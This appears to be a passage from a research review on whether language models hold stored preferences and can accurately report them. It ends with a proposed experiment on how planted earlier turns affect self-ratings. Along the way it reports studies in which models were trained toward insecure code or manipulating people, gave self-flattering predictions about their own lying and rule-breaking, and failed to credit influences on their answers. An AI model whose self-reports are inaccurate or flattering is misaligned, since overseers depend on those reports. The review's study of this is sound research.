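The models could not have kept this order by looking back at earlier choices, so it is good evidence of stored attitudes. But much of the order may be easy to achieve, since almost any writer would rank saving a life above owing money. More capable models also had more similar rankings, which suggests that the rankings came from similar training text, though attitudes learned that way would still be stored.

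A stored attitude should also stay the same when the task changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices between 50 outcomes, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Although 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, the average move between two tasks was only 2.5 places out of 50.

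The exact trade-offs were less stable. The ratio of two outcomes' utilities typically differed by a factor of 1.55 between two tasks. Between the most extreme of the five tasks, it differed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

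Rewording had less influence than changing the task. In a related test on rankings of countries, Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between tasks but in only 3 of 30 tests of paraphrases. Trhlik and colleagues cannot tell whether a new task changes the model's preference or its guess about what the user wants to read. Similarly, someone who writes a Reddit post for a client may express views they don't hold.

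Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found that the order of models' preferences was more stable than their strength. Twelve models chose between investments with different average returns and risks, and all twelve were risk-averse. Moving an option to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it, as could adding a third option that was worse in every respect. These changes rarely reversed a choice unless the model was already close to indifferent. When a model is close to indifferent, its first answer in a conversation is weak evidence of a preference stored in its weights, and an earlier turn is most likely to influence the next one.

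### When models can decline to choose

A forced choice can make a weak preference look firm. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

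When the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, the models gave them 48% to 100% of the time. Removing the neutral answers left mostly firm preferences, which matched the choices in the dilemmas better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings from the comparisons and the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models took a side so rarely that there was little left to rank, so the low correlation doesn't show that their actions contradicted their values.

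Mahajan and colleagues also took a ranking of values from each model's own answers and put it in the model's system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away.

### Preferences that do and don't guide actions

Some stated attitudes predict behaviour in other contexts. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models answered standard survey questions about taking risks, chose between gambles and guaranteed payments, and gave advice on people's real dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. Models that described themselves as more willing to take risks gave riskier advice, but their choices between gambles and payments did not predict their advice. Human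 participants' choices between gambles and payments also did not predict which advice they preferred.

This supports the idea that models have stored attitudes that differ from one model to another, because the surveys and the dilemmas were in separate conversations. It also limits what the investment choices in Buchanan and Foster's study can show, because a model that is cautious with gambles may not be cautious when it gives career advice.

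Other preferences seem to affect only the choices used to measure them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to seven models' choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

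Judges who could not see which outcome the work was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of cases, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because work done after an added appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to some outcomes, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The result doesn't show that the rankings were meaningless, because a translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. But an experimenter who wants to know whether an attitude has changed should measure an action that the attitude is known to affect.

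### Reports of trained-in preferences

Researchers can only estimate the attitudes a model already has, but they can train a new attitude into it and check its reports against a known answer. Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to Lindsey, models that Betley's team had trained to make risk-seeking decisions described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they choose between lotteries, even though the context contained no examples of those decisions.

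In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment's three settings with open-weight models. A Gemma model trained to take risks described this tendency in every test answer. A Qwen model trained to write insecure code described that tendency in 82% to 85% of answers, depending on the training method. Another Gemma model, trained to trick people into saying a particular word, revealed that aim in 56% to 72% of its answers.

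Some of these questions come close to the trained behaviour. For example, a model trained to pick risky options might answer "risk" to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" without describing itself. Bozoukov and colleagues could also reproduce the self-descriptions by adding a single fixed pattern to the model's activations. That pattern might make the model favour risk in any answer, whether the question is about a lottery or about the model. However, patterns from the insecure-code setting produced descriptions of risk-taking in only about 10% of answers, so the effect was not a general tendency to report bad habits.

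Further training can change a model's self-descriptions again. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that became harmful through training described themselves as more harmful, and retraining moved these descriptions back. The pattern was clear in models trained on trivia questions and weaker in those trained on code, which often replied with irrelevant code.

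The most precise test is in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, each of whom chose between options with five features. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat, and the researchers had randomly set how much he cared about its size, ceiling height and so on. The training examples included his choices but not these weightings. Afterwards, the models made new choices for each character and, in separate contexts, reported how much each feature mattered. The table gives the correlation between the reported weightings and those estimated from the trained models' choices.

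| Reports by | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model, also trained to report weightings for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models could not have inferred the weightings from choices in context, because no context contained both a report and a choice. But they had trained on 50 choices by each character, and might have inferred from these that Macbeth likes high ceilings and stored that conclusion in their weights, much as they learn facts about real people. The preferences also belonged to characters the models were playing, so they are not quite the models' own attitudes.

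Lindsey summarizes reports like Betley's as proof that models use privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious and accept that training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions. Choosing between these explanations requires a second model trained on the same examples.

### A model against an outside observer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own answers better than another model could. They first asked models to predict a feature of their own answers, such as whether an answer would be an even number or favour the more profitable option. Before any training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own answers and trained GPT-4o on the same kind and number of facts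 about Llama. On new questions, Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

Llama therefore had some information about itself that GPT-4o had not learned from the examples. It may have worked out its answer internally and then reported a feature of that answer. This would give it access to one particular answer but not necessarily to a general tendency. The models did poorly when the answer was long, such as a story.

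*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested general tendencies instead. Its nine tests measured how often models did things such as lying, breaking rules or abandoning a right answer under pressure, across many situations. The models also had to predict their own rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. Its twelve entries, from six companies, include three models counted twice, once with reasoning and once without.

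| What the predictor saw | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Another predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, about the model) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models, about themselves) |

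Claude Sonnet 4 had the same role as the outsiders in Bem's simulations, and it predicted the model better than the model predicted itself. Claude may just have been better at forecasting than the smaller models in the study. But models also did no better with their own records than with another model's, so private knowledge seems to have added nothing to their predictions.

The last figure in the table somewhat overstates the other models' accuracy, because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error. A fairer comparison is how well each model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour (0.27) and with other models' behaviour (0.25). Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted that their own rate would be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

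Blandfort and Pawar's results can be reconciled with those of Fish and colleagues, whose models' self-descriptions did predict their advice, because the two studies tested self-descriptions in different ways. Fish and colleagues compared models with one another, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model knew in which situations it would behave worse. A person can likewise know that they are cautious by most standards without knowing when they will take a risk.

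Blandfort and Pawar propose another possible explanation for the contrast with Binder's results. A model can compute its answer to one question while reading it, but no single computation contains the rate at which it gives in across hundreds of conversations. If so, a model asked for its view on rent control can produce that view without looking up a record of it. It would have much less information to draw on if asked how often an earlier essay changes its views.

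### Whether a model knows what changed its answer

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested something close to that last question. They gave models a question with a suggested answer and asked them to state at the end what their answer had relied on. They also ran the question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it, and as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times in the runs without it.

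The score was the average of two rates: the share of influential suggestions that the model credited, and the share of suggestions that made no difference that it left out. Guessing scores 0.50, and eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them but also 65% of those that made no difference, so it scored only 0.53. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others, and scored 0.66.

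Zhou and colleagues trained four open-weight models on examples with correct attributions, derived from the models' own answers with and without the suggestion. After training, the models reached 0.85 to 0.90. The paper compares the task to Bem's because the model has to infer what its answer depended on. It checks the inference by removing the suggestion, but doesn't ask another model to make the same judgement, and an observer who knew which questions were hard might do equally well.

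The suggestions came from users, documents, software tools and other AIs, not from the model's own earlier turns. Researchers could extend the method by treating an earlier turn as the information to remove. Until someone does, there is little reason to trust a model's report that its essay did not affect its rating.

### A combined experiment

None of these methods alone can distinguish the four accounts of a model's consistency. An experimenter could combine them by training a known preference into a model and then planting an earlier turn that contradicts it.

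The experimenter would train one copy of an open-weight model to take risks and another to avoid them. Buchanan and Foster have shown that training can set a model's risk tolerance quite precisely. The experimenter would then test both copies in fresh contexts with gambles, survey questions and requests for advice on dilemmas, because the training might have changed only how they choose between gambles. Suppose the first copy rates its willingness to take risks at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second rates its own at 20.

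Next, the risk-taking copy would receive a conversation that already contains an essay in favour of caution. The essay would keep the same wording and place in the conversation, but it would be attributed either to the model itself or to another model, with the same information about both. The conversation would also state whether the writer chose the side or a coin toss decided it. The table gives invented ratings that each account would predict if it alone applied.

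| Essay for caution | General context effect | Contextual self-inference | Consistency imitation | Stored attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, chosen side | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| The model's own, coin toss | 60 | 80 | 60 to 80 | 80 |
| Another model's, chosen side | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Another model's, coin toss | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| None, in a fresh context | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

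Real results would probably be a mixture. If $s$ is the number of points by which an essay lowers the rating, the experimenter can isolate the part of the choice effect that is specific to the model's own essays:

$$(s_{\text{own, chosen}} - s_{\text{own, coin}}) - (s_{\text{other, chosen}} - s_{\text{other, coin}})$$

Suppose the four shifts, in that order, are 20, 8, 10 and 6 points. Choice then adds 12 points for the model's own essays and 4 for another model's, a difference of 8. A general context effect and a single rule for all writers both predict a difference of zero. A positive difference would support self-inference or imitation.

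An experimenter could use training to test whether a model that changes its rating after seeing an essay in its own earlier turn is drawing a sensible conclusion from its behaviour or copying a general human habit. The experimenter could teach one version of the model to write for any side on request, and another to refuse nine times out of ten when it disagrees. An essay is no evidence of the first version's view, but the second version is ten times as likely to write the essay if it agrees as if it doesn't. If the model draws sensible conclusions from its behaviour, the second version should therefore change its rating more than the first, whereas if it copies a human habit, both should change about equally. The second version might also be more likely to notice that it would not have written the essay, so the experimenter would have to ask it afterwards who wrote it.

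Under Bem's theory, a copy with a weak trained preference, such as one that answers 55 in fresh contexts, should rely on its essay more than one that answers 80. To test this, check whether the difference in the formula grows as the preference gets weaker. A larger change in the overall rating is not enough, because most kinds of persuasion work better on weak views.

After the rating, the experimenter would ask for advice on a dilemma in a separate branch of the same conversation. If the rating fell to 60 but the advice stayed as bold as in a fresh context, the essay would have changed how the model describes itself but not how it behaves. If the advice also became more cautious, the essay would have affected behaviour too, but text about caution could have that effect no matter who wrote it. The experimenter would therefore need to compare the effects of essays by different authors on the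 advice as well as on the ratings.

Several studies have used parts of this design. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have known preferences and compared the models' reports with their choices, but did not plant an earlier turn. Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by further training and found that its predictions about itself changed to match. Wang and colleagues planted texts that went against preferences Claude Opus 4.5 already had, but did not vary who the texts were attributed to. Kumaran and colleagues varied the author of an earlier answer, and Lehr and colleagues varied whether the model chose which side to take.

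### What a fresh context cannot decide

In the combined experiment, all four accounts predict a rating of 80 once the essay is removed from the context. The essay never changed the model's weights, so its effect ends when it is removed, whether it worked as evidence about the model, as a pattern to imitate or as ordinary text. The disappearance of a shift in a fresh context therefore cannot show which of these caused it.

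In people, the same result would be stronger evidence that a change of opinion did not last. A student who returns to their old opinion a week after writing an essay still remembers writing it, whereas a model in a fresh context is more like a student who never wrote the essay.

The fresh context is still useful for checking that the trained preference is intact and for measuring the size of the shift, but it doesn't show that the shifted answer was an accident of the conversation. If the experimenter sends the same transcript a hundred times and the rating is always near 60, the model has a stable tendency to answer that way after that essay. This tendency is also in the weights, even though the cautious view appears only when the essay is in the context.

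An earlier turn can have a lasting effect if a developer later trains the model on the conversation. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the models partly learned to describe what they used to do. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on essays labelled as its own and another on the same essays labelled as a stranger's, then question both in new conversations. If the first copy's answers changed more, that would show that the authorship label affected training, which tests within a single conversation cannot show.
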